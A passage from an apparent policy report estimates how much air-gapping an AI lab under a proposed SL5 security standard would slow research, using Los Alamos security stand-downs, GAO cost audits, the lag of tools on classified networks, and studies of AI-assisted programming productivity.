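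Unhappy users can leave an optional trial, which makes it cheap, but the lab learns less about what happens when nobody has an alternative. Someone who gets stuck while testing a secure system can still search the web on another screen, so the trial may look more successful than full isolation would be. A longer test with a whole team, including its most skeptical members, would be more informative but would cost more.

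Preparation of this kind mainly reduces the time lost during the switch itself. If progress fell by half during a six-month switch, the lab would lose three months. If careful preparation limited the fall to a fifth, it would lose about five weeks. After the switch, a lasting slowdown of 10 percent would take another five weeks or so every year, with or without preparation. Early trials might reduce this slowdown too, by helping the lab remove the most annoying procedures, but they can't remove the part caused by the air gap.

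### What labs have done so far

Neither the Task Force nor any AI company has published a pilot of the SL5 design or a measurement of how much the design would slow research. The Task Force plans to produce working prototypes. Cale describes the cables, websites and weight-access trial as toy examples and does not report that any lab has tried them.

The draft is also incomplete, because it covers only preparations that take a long time. It leaves out many other controls that SL5 would need, including most of those in existing government standards for secret systems. Thiergart and colleagues expect to add these controls later, which will probably increase the burden on researchers. They also don't know whether AI chips with the security features that the draft's measures need will be available in time. Current Nvidia chips, for instance, still depend on the host computer's processor for part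 of their protection, and Nvidia does not claim that they resist physical attack. Chip companies need years to add such features, so a lab that has not asked for them early may have to choose between weaker security and waiting for new hardware.

Security staff from several large AI companies helped with the draft, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The acknowledgments state that being thanked does not imply endorsement, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a commitment to adopt the standard.

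Both companies also need much stronger security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, says security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third level. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats state attackers with sophisticated new methods as beyond what its safeguards can handle, and adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said better protection would require companies to isolate systems and restrict staff access. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported that these steps could slow model development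 but gave no estimate of how much.

The closest thing to a lab's account of the cost is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work. Weeks later, a significant number of workloads were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

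OpenAI's experience fits the argument for planning, since the company was rebuilding its research systems while trying to use them. But it does not show that making the same changes earlier would have been easy. The engineers would still have had to do much of the work, and the company has not published the delay in months or compared it with a planned change. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, but security was only part of the reason, as it also wanted more evidence that its models were behaving safely. Its monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, but a lab could run such a system with or without an air gap.

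In October, OpenAI went further and announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). At least one leading lab is therefore willing to accept some isolation for safety. SL5 would also disconnect the researchers' own working network from the internet.

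## Delays from security crises and from daily procedure

OpenAI's delays followed a security incident, and so did the longest stoppages at the weapons laboratories. Someone could therefore argue that isolation itself slows research little, because breaches and the crackdowns after them caused the lost time, and a well-run isolated network would avoid most of it. A counterargument is that classified work keeps producing crises, because people must keep track of thousands of secret objects and are punished severely for losing one. An AI lab could plan to avoid crises, but it would have to follow the daily procedures for as long as it stayed isolated.

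### The 2004 stand-down

On July 7, 2004, after an inventory, staff at Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, halted all work with classified removable media on July 15 and almost all other work the next day. Holian (2004), a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, wrote in the opinion article *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* that Nanos told staff he would restart the laboratory with ten people if he had to.

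GAO reported that someone had entered inventory numbers for two disks that were never made, and that the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the mistake. News of this reached the public within weeks. *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (Physics Today, 2004) traced the first reports to a New Mexico television station in mid-August. The stand-down continued anyway, partly because managers were also worried about accidents. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before the halt, up from 81 in fiscal 2002.

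Managers and NNSA officials sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level, which determined how hard the activity would be to restart.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Approved to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 75 percent by July 31, 2004; all by August 18 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial work | 83 percent by October 25, 2004; all by December 16 |
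| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified media | 21 percent by October 25, 2004; 78 percent by February 3, 2005 |

For low-risk work, supervisors met each employee individually and checked that they had done the required reading and training. For riskier work, each team assessed itself, and a board of senior managers and NNSA officials reviewed the result. High-risk work also needed an independent inspection, and only the deputy secretary of energy could approve a return to using classified media. The teams found 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. The last store of classified media reopened on January 27, 2005, more than six months after the halt. A few essential activities, such as explosive tests for the weapons program, had continued under special supervision. The stand-down officially ended on May 27, when the last of these returned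 to normal rules.

Within five weeks, 89 percent of activities had resumed. That figure counts activities, not people or the amount of research, and the 18 high-risk activities included much of the work that only a weapons laboratory does.

### Two estimates of the cost

The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, and NNSA estimated it at no more than $370 million. Both based their estimates on the payroll of the units that had stopped work, but they disagreed about when a unit had resumed work. GAO illustrated the difference with a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labor and spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work.

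| Stage of the restart | Daily cost, laboratory's method | Daily cost, NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has resumed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work has resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work has resumed | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Everything has resumed | $0 | $0 |

NNSA counted a unit as completely idle even if its staff were all back at their desks but could not yet open a safe of classified disks. It also added a full share of overheads such as management and administration, which made up $154 million of its total. The laboratory counted support staff only for the time when their own work had stopped. If it had also counted the support they gave to units that were still idle, its estimate would have been about $155 million.

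GAO accepted neither figure, because nobody had recorded how employees spent their time. The laboratory's finance chief said that recording it would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes and distracted people from the restart. Managers instead estimated the percentages and revised them in January 2005. By then, scientists who could not do their normal experiments had written papers, planned future work and cleared a backlog of low-risk projects, so the revised percentages may have overstated how much low-risk work they usually did. The laboratory's estimate also left out the four months or more that the review board's 15 members had spent on the restart. NNSA officials acknowledged that their own figure was too high, because it included a lot of work that had continued. Neither estimate covered the 3,047 later repairs or the future cost of delayed programs.

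The laboratory cost about $2 billion to operate in fiscal 2004. The lower estimate is 6 percent of that, or about 22 days of spending, and NNSA's upper limit is 18.5 percent, or about 68 days. The true cost is probably between $155 million and $370 million, and nearer the bottom of that range, because most activities resumed long before NNSA stopped counting them.

Holian thought the laboratory had lost more than two months of productivity, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Two months of the $2.3 billion budget he cited is about $380 million, close to NNSA's limit, but the loss would be that large only if nobody did anything useful in that time. A laboratory spokesman disagreed, saying in Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) that the focus on safety and security had cost nothing above normal operations. He was right that spending did not rise, since the government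 would have paid the same salaries anyway, but the laboratory lost research that those salaries would normally have paid for.

### What fell behind schedule

GAO asked program managers about their schedules to find out how much research the laboratory had lost. The managers said that almost all programs had recovered by the end of fiscal 2005 and that the nuclear weapons programs had changed only one major delivery date. The weapons programs had kept their other dates by dropping less important tests, shortening the time for analyzing data and using up the slack in their schedules. These changes would have made a surprising test result harder to deal with, but by late 2005 the tests had mostly confirmed the laboratory's predictions.

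The simulation program is the closest parallel to an AI lab. Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September 2004, even though the supercomputers stayed on and scientists at Livermore could still use them. The program missed three of its 13 milestones for the fiscal year that ended that month, and reached them in November and the following March. Staff regularly worked overtime to catch up. The program's head said longer-term work was still at risk, including a new method for measuring the uncertainty in weapons simulations. The halt did give the program time to finish a review of software quality.

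The clearest delay from a security rule happened at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Before Pantex can handle a weapon in a new way, its staff walk through the process and list what could go wrong, and scientists at Los Alamos work out the consequences. The two sites exchanged these scenarios on classified removable media, so the exchange stopped when Los Alamos stopped using the media. Pantex finished the hazard analysis for the B61 bomb just over six months late and the one for the W88 warhead just under three months late, although the W88 work had already slipped a little before the halt.

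### Separating safety from security

GAO could not separate the cost of the halt on classified media at Los Alamos from other costs. It also did not sort the delays by cause, but they can be roughly grouped from its descriptions.

| Delayed work | Effect | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analyses at Pantex | About three and six months late | Security, because the data traveled on classified media |
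| Classified simulation at Los Alamos | Two months without classified computing | Security |
| Inspection of warhead detonators, due to move to Livermore | Probably a year late | Both, because Los Alamos could ship neither the detonators nor the records on classified media |
| Radioactive parts for Sandia's neutron generators, which help start a nuclear explosion | Sandia could not build 300 generators | Safety |
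| Repairs to an X-ray machine for photographing mock weapons as they implode | Completion six months late | Safety |

The safety part of the stand-down did not depend on secrecy. The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory outside the weapons program, stopped work for about five months after an electrical accident in October 2004. Livermore closed its plutonium facility over safety problems in January 2005 and could restart only some of the work that October. At Los Alamos, the order also stopped gene sequencing, climate modeling and protein-folding research, according to Rankin's *Los Alamos science on hold*. The laboratory flew home visiting researchers, including some from foreign universities, who had come to use its powerful magnets.

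Jerry Paul, NNSA's principal deputy administrator, told Congress that the agency worried more about inattention to safety procedures than about the disks, which had been the focus of public attention (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2005).

Holian disputed even this reason for the halt. Holian and a colleague used their idle time to compare injury rates and found that from 2000 onward Los Alamos had done better than comparable DOE laboratories and the chemical company DuPont. NNSA was relying on a different measure, the number of small failures that can come before a rare disaster, so both could have been right. Holian also pointed out that Sandia and a DOE office in Albuquerque had recently had similar cases of missing media without anyone blaming a "cowboy" culture. If those cases were comparable, the length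 of the stand-down was due in large part to the laboratory's reputation in Washington. An AI company wouldn't start with that reputation but might acquire one like it after a breach of its own.

### Halts that were only about security

On July 23, 2004, DOE ordered every site that used the most sensitive classified media to stop until it had counted and secured them. Almost all the sites were working again within six weeks. The sites other than Los Alamos reported costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. Livermore and Sandia each spent more than $1.5 billion a year, so Livermore's cost was at most about 0.3 percent of its annual spending, or roughly one day's work.

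The gap between one day at Livermore and at least three weeks at Los Alamos overstates the difference between the laboratories. The other sites mainly counted the cost of taking inventories, destroying unneeded disks, writing procedures and training people. They may have left out the lost time of scientists who could not work, whereas the Los Alamos figures are mostly pay for people whose work had stopped. Several offices reported no cost because they considered the inventory part of the job, and GAO could not verify the sites' figures. Still, the DOE-wide order is the better guide to the cost of a halt made purely for security, and that cost appears to be small when a laboratory can find all its disks.

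In 1999 the government halted classified computing at all three weapons laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Labs Halt Use of Classified Computers* (1999) attributed the order to security concerns and fear of espionage. In *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (1999), Richardson confirmed that somebody at Los Alamos had moved secret weapons codes to an unclassified system, and said he had suspended the computing on April 2. He lifted the suspension two weeks later. In June the laboratories held a two-day security program, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) release *Energy Secretary Richardson Orders Department-wide 'Security Stand-Down'* (1999), and most other DOE sites stopped work for up to a day in August. DOE gave no cost for any of these halts.

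The rules introduced during the two weeks may have slowed research more than the halt itself. Technicians sealed hard drives and made it impossible to move data from the classified to the unclassified side within a work area. From then on, two people had to authorize every transfer of an unclassified file out of a classified computer, so scientists had to find a second person each time they needed a file. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson saw a similar effect at Los Alamos in the summer of 2000, after the two hard drives went missing. His *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011) describes a senior warhead designer going through locked cabinets and stamping "secret" on the second-to-last page of every report, in case the stamped last page fell off.

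Security crises also interrupt work on connected networks. After hackers broke into DOE's unclassified systems, the department took two laboratories off the internet for up to a week, according to Nextgov's *GAO again fails Energy security* (2000). In one of these cases, in October 1999, staff needed the time to change users' passwords, according to Route Fifty's *Energy's security still unfit, report says* (2000). An isolated lab would avoid most break-ins of this kind, which would offset some of the time it loses to its own security crises.

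### Disks as a source of crises

Gusterson thought the layout of Los Alamos explained its missing storage media better than the supposed arrogance of its scientists. Staff worked on several mesas across a very large site but had to keep their disks in a central store, so somebody was likely to hold on to a disk sometimes. Livermore did not insist on one central store, and it had moved much of its secret data to a diskless system that scientists reached over a secure cable.

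This explanation fits the drives that went missing in 2000 better than the 2004 disk incident, which involved a clerical error and a cover-up. Livermore still had enough disks in 2004 to report the largest cost of any site outside Los Alamos. But Gusterson's main point seems right, because a laboratory with fewer disks has fewer to lose and fewer records to get wrong.

Los Alamos later reached much the same conclusion. It had more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media in late 2003, and cut that to about 20,000 by March 2005 by moving data to secure networks and destroying disks. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a January 2008 letter to Congress, reported the laboratory's count as 4,472, about 95 percent below the 2003 level. Over the same period, the laboratory closed 28 of its 142 vaults and vault-type rooms.

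It put the remaining media into 20 central libraries and 13 smaller satellite offices. Specialist custodians counted the disks every day at first, and every week after NNSA relaxed the rule in February 2005. Scientists no longer had to keep the records, but anyone who needed a disk presumably had to go to a library for it, and neither GAO nor the congressional committee reported how long that took. An AI lab that followed the SL5 draft would carry trained models between sites on encrypted drives. These are the kind of object that caused the trouble at Los Alamos, although the AI lab would probably have far fewer of them.

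### What ordinary years cost

Classified computing also costs money when nothing goes wrong. Los Alamos spent $433 million on its classified network between 2001 and 2008, an average of $54 million a year. In 2008 it spent $80 million, or about $21,000 for each of the network's roughly 3,800 users. Only $45 million of the total went to the core program for protecting the network, and the laboratory told GAO that the program's funding was too low in 2007 and 2008. The laboratory would still have to spend most of the rest without an air gap, since scientists need computers, storage and technical support on any network.

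A later GAO report, also titled *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (June 2008), put the laboratory's whole security budget for fiscal 2007 at $188 million, with more than 900 staff. That was 7 percent of the laboratory's $2.7 billion budget and more than its own estimate of the cost of the 2004 stand-down. The security budget also covers guarding plutonium, which an AI company would not need to do.

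None of these sums includes the time scientists spend waiting. Livermore's published transfer times are the most specific figures available for a normal day, but they exclude the classifier's review, which is probably the least predictable part of sending a file out. The only figure available for system approvals is a deadline. After police found classified documents and a memory stick at a contract worker's home in 2006, the energy secretary ordered Los Alamos to have every classified computer system approved again by the end of 2008. The laboratory had about 17 months, but GAO did not report how long each approval took or whether anyone had to stop work while waiting.

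Auditors are unlikely to find such delays by accident. They usually came to Los Alamos after a scandal, and Congress asked them about missing secrets, weak controls and spending. GAO reported that NNSA, on its advice, told contractors in March 2006 to set up separate accounting codes whenever they halt operations, so the cost of the next stand-down should be easier to measure. But a scientist who waits an hour for a file review on a normal day, or loses an afternoon to out-of-date software, will probably charge the time to the project, and the accounts will show it as research.

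By a rough comparison, these small delays could take up as much time as the security halts did. The 1999 and 2004 halts together kept Los Alamos scientists off their classified computers for about 11 weeks, or about 2 percent of the ten years from 1999 to 2008. A scientist who lost ten minutes of every eight-hour day to passwords, walks and file transfers would also lose about 2 percent of their working time.

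The halts would still be worse than daily procedure for an AI lab in a close race, because they arrive all at once. A two-month halt to all its research within a two-year period would set the lab back by up to two months, as much as a steady slowdown of 8 percent. But if daily procedure took an hour a day instead of ten minutes, it would take up more than 12 percent of every working year, and the audits of Los Alamos are consistent with either duration.

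## Whether tools inside an isolated network keep up

Researchers can lose time to old tools as well as to slow procedures. A scientist whose software is a year behind the public version may get less done than someone outside, even without ever waiting for a file transfer. The weapons laboratories have published no measure of this loss, but they and their suppliers have announced when some tools arrived, which gives a rough idea of how far the tools lag behind public versions.

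The lag matters more than it used to, because the tools now include AI models that write code. Some people argue that isolation will become a greater disadvantage every year as these models improve. Others reply that an AI lab makes its own models and can run them inside the isolated network. That seems right for writing code, but models also depend on packages, data and web pages from outside.

### Five dated comparisons

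| Tool | General release | On a classified laboratory system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing from Amazon | 2006 | June 2026, for weapons data | 20 years |
| Amazon's cloud for secret government data | November 2017 | June 2026, for weapons data | 8½ years |
| Microsoft's Office 365 | June 2011 | By June 2025, at Sandia | Up to 14 years |
| An AI assistant of the ChatGPT kind | November 2022 | By August 2025, at Los Alamos | Up to 2 years 9 months |
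| OpenAI's o3 model | April 2025 | By August 2025, at Los Alamos | Up to 4½ months |

The five comparisons rest on only three arrival dates, which is too few for a meaningful average. The dates are also not a random sample, because officials announce a new cloud or a famous AI model but rarely a new compiler. Some of the lags are upper limits, because a laboratory may have had the tool before anyone mentioned it in public. The laboratories may also have run smaller AI models on classified machines before 2025 without publicity.

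### Why the cloud took so long

NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and software that run in Amazon's data centers. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. NNSA expects the environment to connect its laboratories and production plants so they can use the same tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. The environment will also run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

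NNSA called this the first cloud with agency-wide authorization for such data, but its staff had already used other classified clouds. In Federal News Network's *Cloud Exchange 2022* (2022), NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, said the agency used commercial clouds largely on unclassified systems and had only begun a pilot on a classified one. GovCIO Media & Research's *Nuclear Security Administration Targets Commercial Cloud For Classified Data* likewise described the effort as in its very early stages. By June 2025, according to MeriTalk, Wolff was celebrating NNSA's fifth agency-wide cloud and said many of the five were classified.

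Wolff also explained that NNSA runs two large secret networks. Sandia had already moved to Microsoft 365 (formerly Office 365) on one, and seven other laboratories were following. The weapons programs use the other, where NNSA had been working with Amazon for some time. Stern (2025), in *Sandia honored with NNSA CIO awards*, reported that a Sandia team had won an award for putting Microsoft's secret cloud and Office 365 on the national security network. Classified staff therefore had modern office software at least a year before the 2026 authorization, and the 20-year lag applies only to weapons data.

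The air gap explains very little of the delay. Files reach Livermore's classified network within minutes, and Amazon had offered a cloud for secret data since 2017. Most of the delay must have come from contracts, security approvals, money and the agency's priorities. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, made a similar argument in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). He said that government once led the world in buying supercomputers, but industry now spends far more on AI, and an agency that takes five to seven years to buy something can't keep up.

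Speaking at an Amazon event, Williams also argued that cloud services solve the problem because everything in the cloud keeps pace with industry. This is only partly true of a classified cloud. Amazon's regions for secret data have no connection to its public ones, so the company has to install every new service and update there separately. A good contract can shorten the resulting delay.

The cloud's late arrival probably did less harm to simulation than to collaboration. The laboratories had some of the world's fastest computers throughout, so weapons designers did not need Amazon's cloud to run simulations. But the laboratories lacked an easy way for several sites to work on one engineering model. Wolff told MeriTalk that he did not want staff to keep sending pieces of work back and forth between sites while NNSA had seven weapons programs under way.

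Remote access also came late. A federal program lets staff reach classified networks over ordinary internet connections with approved commercial encryption. According to GovCIO Media & Research, few agencies used it until the pandemic. Stern reported that NNSA's version, built by a Sandia team, started in January 2025, almost five years after the pandemic began. It lets some staff do classified work in approved rooms away from the laboratory. An AI lab could do the same, though the SL5 draft would require a shielded room at the remote end.

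The cloud's 20-year lag is a poor forecast for an AI company, because the company could approve its own software and sign its own contracts. It would be a better forecast if the company had to run its isolated network under government rules, with government officials approving each new tool.

### An AI model arrives by briefcase

OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos much faster. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported on January 30 that OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1, or another of OpenAI's reasoning models, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. OpenAI released o3, a stronger model than o1, to the public on April 16. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights.

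Venado began as an unclassified machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August. If the move came earlier in the summer, the lag was shorter than the four and a half months in the table. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and OpenAI describes the model as a shared resource for them.

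The lag was short because Los Alamos had prepared. It already owned a machine with 2,560 suitable Nvidia chips, had planned from the start to move it to a secure network, and had an agreement with OpenAI before the public could use o3. If Los Alamos and OpenAI had reached that agreement only when o3 came out, and the announcement had still followed seven months later, scientists would have had the model in about mid-November.

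An installed model also falls behind newer releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running the company's latest reasoning model. When Vox's Joshua Keating visited in January 2026, o3 was nine months old, and he described no newer model on the machine. If a laboratory installs a new model every six months, each a month after its public release, its scientists will be one to seven months behind the public, or four on average. Installing a new model every month would cut the average to a month and a half. The briefcase journey probably took a day, so the interval between updates matters far more than the time spent carrying each one in.

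Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on it. This suggests that scientists had already wanted such a tool. But this is one manager's account of use, which may have little to do with how much more research people finished. He also did not separate the first months, when people used the model for open science, from the period after the move.

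The move also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. Los Alamos responded by planning two more AI machines for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. An organization with two separate networks needs enough hardware for both, because the other side can no longer use any machine it moves to the isolated one.

Before Venado, weapons scientists could use AI on the unclassified side. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a private copy of ChatGPT that Sandia set up for its staff, who may ask it sensitive questions but not classified ones. A scientist could use it for a general programming problem, but would have had to leave out the classified details to get help with a bug that appears only with classified data.

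Running the model inside the isolated network removes that restriction and keeps the supplier from seeing the questions. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue on these grounds in *Securing Intelligence* that defense organizations and research laboratories should run AI on air-gapped systems. They cite Samsung, whose source code leaked through ChatGPT. An isolated lab can give its model more of its secrets than a connected lab would risk, which might make the model more useful.

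### Seventy packages that somebody else wrote

A simulation code depends on many smaller pieces of software. Gamblin and Katz (2023), in *Overcoming Challenges to Continuous Integration in HPC*, counted the components of ARES, a physics code that Livermore does not release. Livermore wrote about 30 of them for internal use and released another dozen or so to the public. Outsiders wrote the remaining 70 or so. Gamblin and Katz thought that one organization would not have the resources to rewrite everything it now gets from open-source developers.

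Most of those outside developers never use a laboratory supercomputer. On the open internet, a proposed change to a package usually triggers automatic tests, and the developer fixes any failures before anyone adopts the change. Supercomputing centers seldom allow such tests on their machines, because a stranger's code could reach other users' files. Laboratory staff therefore find the problems later, when the developer has moved on and has less reason to help. Livermore has worked on setting up a separate cluster, with no sensitive data, where public tests could run. But administrators, who are already in short supply, would have to maintain a second machine and keep its software identical to that on the main ones.

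Gamblin and Katz were writing about supercomputers in general, including unclassified ones, so secrecy causes only part of the trouble. Supercomputers are unusual machines, and the maker's license can forbid copying its software to a cloud for testing. An AI lab would have fewer of these problems, because much AI software is already written for the same few kinds of chip.

The laboratories have also reduced the work with Spack, a free program created at Livermore that fetches a piece of software and everything it depends on, then builds it all for a particular machine. Gamblin's *Spack Update* (2023) reported that the time needed to move ARES to a new type of computer had fallen from two weeks to three hours. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ASC news highlight for HQ, 12/11/18* (2018) credited more than 330 contributors with sharing the upkeep of over 3,000 packages. Both accounts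 come from the laboratory that created Spack, and neither measures the time on a classified network, but a fall from weeks to hours is too large to be explained by promotion alone.

Spack's tutorial recommends a mirror for machines with no internet connection. The user runs Spack on a connected computer to download the source code of every package needed, then copies the collection to the isolated machine. Spack looks in the mirror before it tries to download anything. Because everything arrives at once, the user avoids the repeated crossings in the earlier Livermore example.

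Fuller (2023) gives a Sandia developer's view in *Adoption and Usage of Spack in ALEGRA DevOps and Development*. ALEGRA is a physics code about 34 years old that uses roughly 30 third-party libraries, some with proprietary licenses. Most of its customers must install it on their own air-gapped systems, and some have machines unlike any at Sandia. Fuller's team wrote one command that packs the code with its dependencies and another that installs the bundle on the customer's system.

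The team's first attempt to adopt Spack went less well. It made a private copy, changed it to suit local needs and hid the details from developers behind its own commands. The scripts that joined the pieces together often broke when the team updated Spack. Fuller advised against wrapping the public tool, and recommended extending it only in the ways its designers intended and sending any necessary changes back to them. That advice is harder to follow on an isolated network, where a private fix is the quickest answer to most problems and sending a change back requires a classifier's review.

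Government laboratories can replace some outside tools. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) reports that the weapons laboratories built operating systems, compilers and communication libraries for their supercomputers, and expects them to build more as commercial chips become less suited to their needs. But the laboratories built these tools because vendors did not sell what they wanted, and ARES still depends on its 70 outside packages.

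There is less evidence about everyday debugging. The accounts above come from one code team at each of two laboratories and from Spack's creators, and nobody has published how many hours developers on classified networks lose to missing documentation or to looking up error messages on another computer. One developer who spent about six years on an air-gapped military network called the work annoying but doable, though he was arguing that AI labs should isolate their research.

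### When the lab makes the tools

Improving AI tools could increase the share of output lost to isolation. Suppose AI makes a developer on the open internet *s* times as productive as one with no AI, and the tools inside the air gap make a developer *r* times as productive. Isolation then reduces the developer's output by a fraction 1 − *r*/*s*.

With no AI inside, *r* is 1, and the loss is 17 percent if outside tools raise productivity by a fifth and 50 percent if they double it. A laboratory with an older model might have an *r* of 1.6 when the outside figure is 2, a loss of 20 percent. So the critics are right that isolation causes a larger loss as AI improves, provided that the isolated network has no AI or falls behind.

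An AI lab need not fall behind on its own models, because it usually uses them internally before it sells them. The models already run in the lab's own data centers, and it needs nobody's permission to let staff use them. Los Alamos, by contrast, had to wait for OpenAI to release a model and then bring it in.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Losing access to the model through isolation would badly hurt engineers' work at such a company, and no serious plan for an isolated AI lab would cut off that access. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could still send questions to the strongest models, and even those who lose interactive coding could have a model prepare their experiments in batches.

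The 90 percent figure does not measure how much output Anthropic's engineers would lose without Claude. Suppose writing code used to fill 40 percent of a researcher's week and the model now does that part ten times faster, while thinking up experiments and waiting for them to run take as long as before. The same work then takes 64 percent of a week, and losing the model would reduce output by 36 percent.

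Controlled studies give lower figures, partly because they tested older tools than people use now. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a follow-up that began later in 2025, programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain.

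METR thought the follow-up probably understated the gain from AI. Many programmers did not want to work without AI, even for part of a paid experiment, so some did not take part and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. An isolated lab with poor internal tools may lose staff for the same reason. If the 18 percent figure is right, a programmer who lost access to AI would produce 18 percent less, and the loss is probably larger with the much better models of late 2026.

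Neither trial measured how much of the benefit remains on an isolated network, since the programmers could use the web whether or not they used AI. METR also did not study researchers at AI companies, who write a lot of new code for short experiments and may gain more from AI than people maintaining a large old project.

Some AI tools would still be missing. A lab's engineers may like an editor or testing service from another company. That company would have to agree to install its product inside the air gap and send updates there. Arranging this for one tool is easy enough, but ten tools would need a contract and security review for each, and staff to maintain them. The lab could ask its own model to build replacements, but would then have to maintain those too.

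### What still has to come from outside

A language model inside an isolated network can recall much of the manuals, textbooks and millions of discussions of error messages in its training data. This makes it easier to work behind an air gap in 2026 than in 2015, when a programmer who could not search the web had only the manuals on the network and nearby colleagues.

But a model's training data ends at a cutoff date. For o3 that was around the middle of 2024, so the model on Venado was already more than a year out of date when Los Alamos announced it. Such a model can explain an old library very well but has no information about a version released last month. Without web search, it may confidently describe commands that no longer exist.

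| Need | What an internal model can replace | What still has to cross the air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, testing and reviewing code | Nearly all of the outside help | Nothing |
| Explaining an error | Most searches about older software | Reports of newly discovered bugs |
| A missing library | A small one, or a repair to an old version | Large packages, security fixes and chip makers' software |
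| Documentation | Explanations it can work out from the source code | Manuals for new products |
| Research papers and web search | Searches of a stored copy | Anything published since the last delivery |
| Training data | Some practice problems and synthetic text | New human writing, and records of how people use the models |
| Help from an outside expert | Routine questions | The expert's own experience, and usually a reviewed description of the problem |

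The lab can handle most of the software by bringing in a full mirror of the public package collections at fixed intervals. If it did so once a week and screened each delivery for three days, a new release would wait three to ten days, or about a week on average. That lag is much shorter than any in the weapons laboratories' record, and it helps slightly, because outsiders often discover a malicious package within days of its release. Chip makers' software is harder to handle, because their manuals and source code are partly private and a model can't reconstruct them reliably.

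In the earlier example of a crash in a faulty library, the developer made five crossings. A good model inside the air gap could find the fault, fix it and test the fix the same afternoon, with no crossings. The lab would then have its own version of the library, which somebody would have to reconcile with the public version at the next delivery. Fuller's team had this trouble with a single tool. A lab whose models repaired hundreds of packages this way could spend much of the saved time reconciling versions, unless the models did that work too.

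Training data are the most difficult item on the list. Models that browse the web or use online services learn best by practicing on real sites and services, so an isolated lab must build imitations. OpenAI has already accepted this loss by cutting off live internet access during frontier training. Outside data matter less in mathematics and programming, where a lab can write problems and check the answers by machine. Synthetic text can't supply next month's news or show what customers are struggling with, but a lab could collect both on its connected side and send them in after the screening that the SL5 draft requires.

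When research is automated, any wait to bring material into an isolated network delays a project by a larger proportion. Suppose a project has 20 consecutive steps, and one needs a package that takes a day to arrive. If a person takes a working day for each step, the project takes 21 days instead of 20, a 5 percent delay. If AI agents finish each step in an hour, the project takes 44 hours instead of 20, more than twice as long.

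When one project stalls, the lab could move its agents to another, so total output would fall much less than the speed of the stalled project. A well-stocked mirror would also make such stalls rare. But the stalls that do happen would delay the projects the lab most wants to finish quickly, and a weekly delivery that suits human programmers would be slow for their agents. The lab could schedule deliveries every few hours only if it trusted automatic screening enough to do most of the checks without people.

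## Fewer collaborators and fewer recruits

A lab can bring papers and software into an isolated network on a schedule, but the people who wrote them stay outside. Scientists inside lose some of the colleagues who would have checked their work or told them about something better. The lab also loses potential recruits who cannot get a clearance or will not wait for one.

### Outside colleagues at the weapons laboratories

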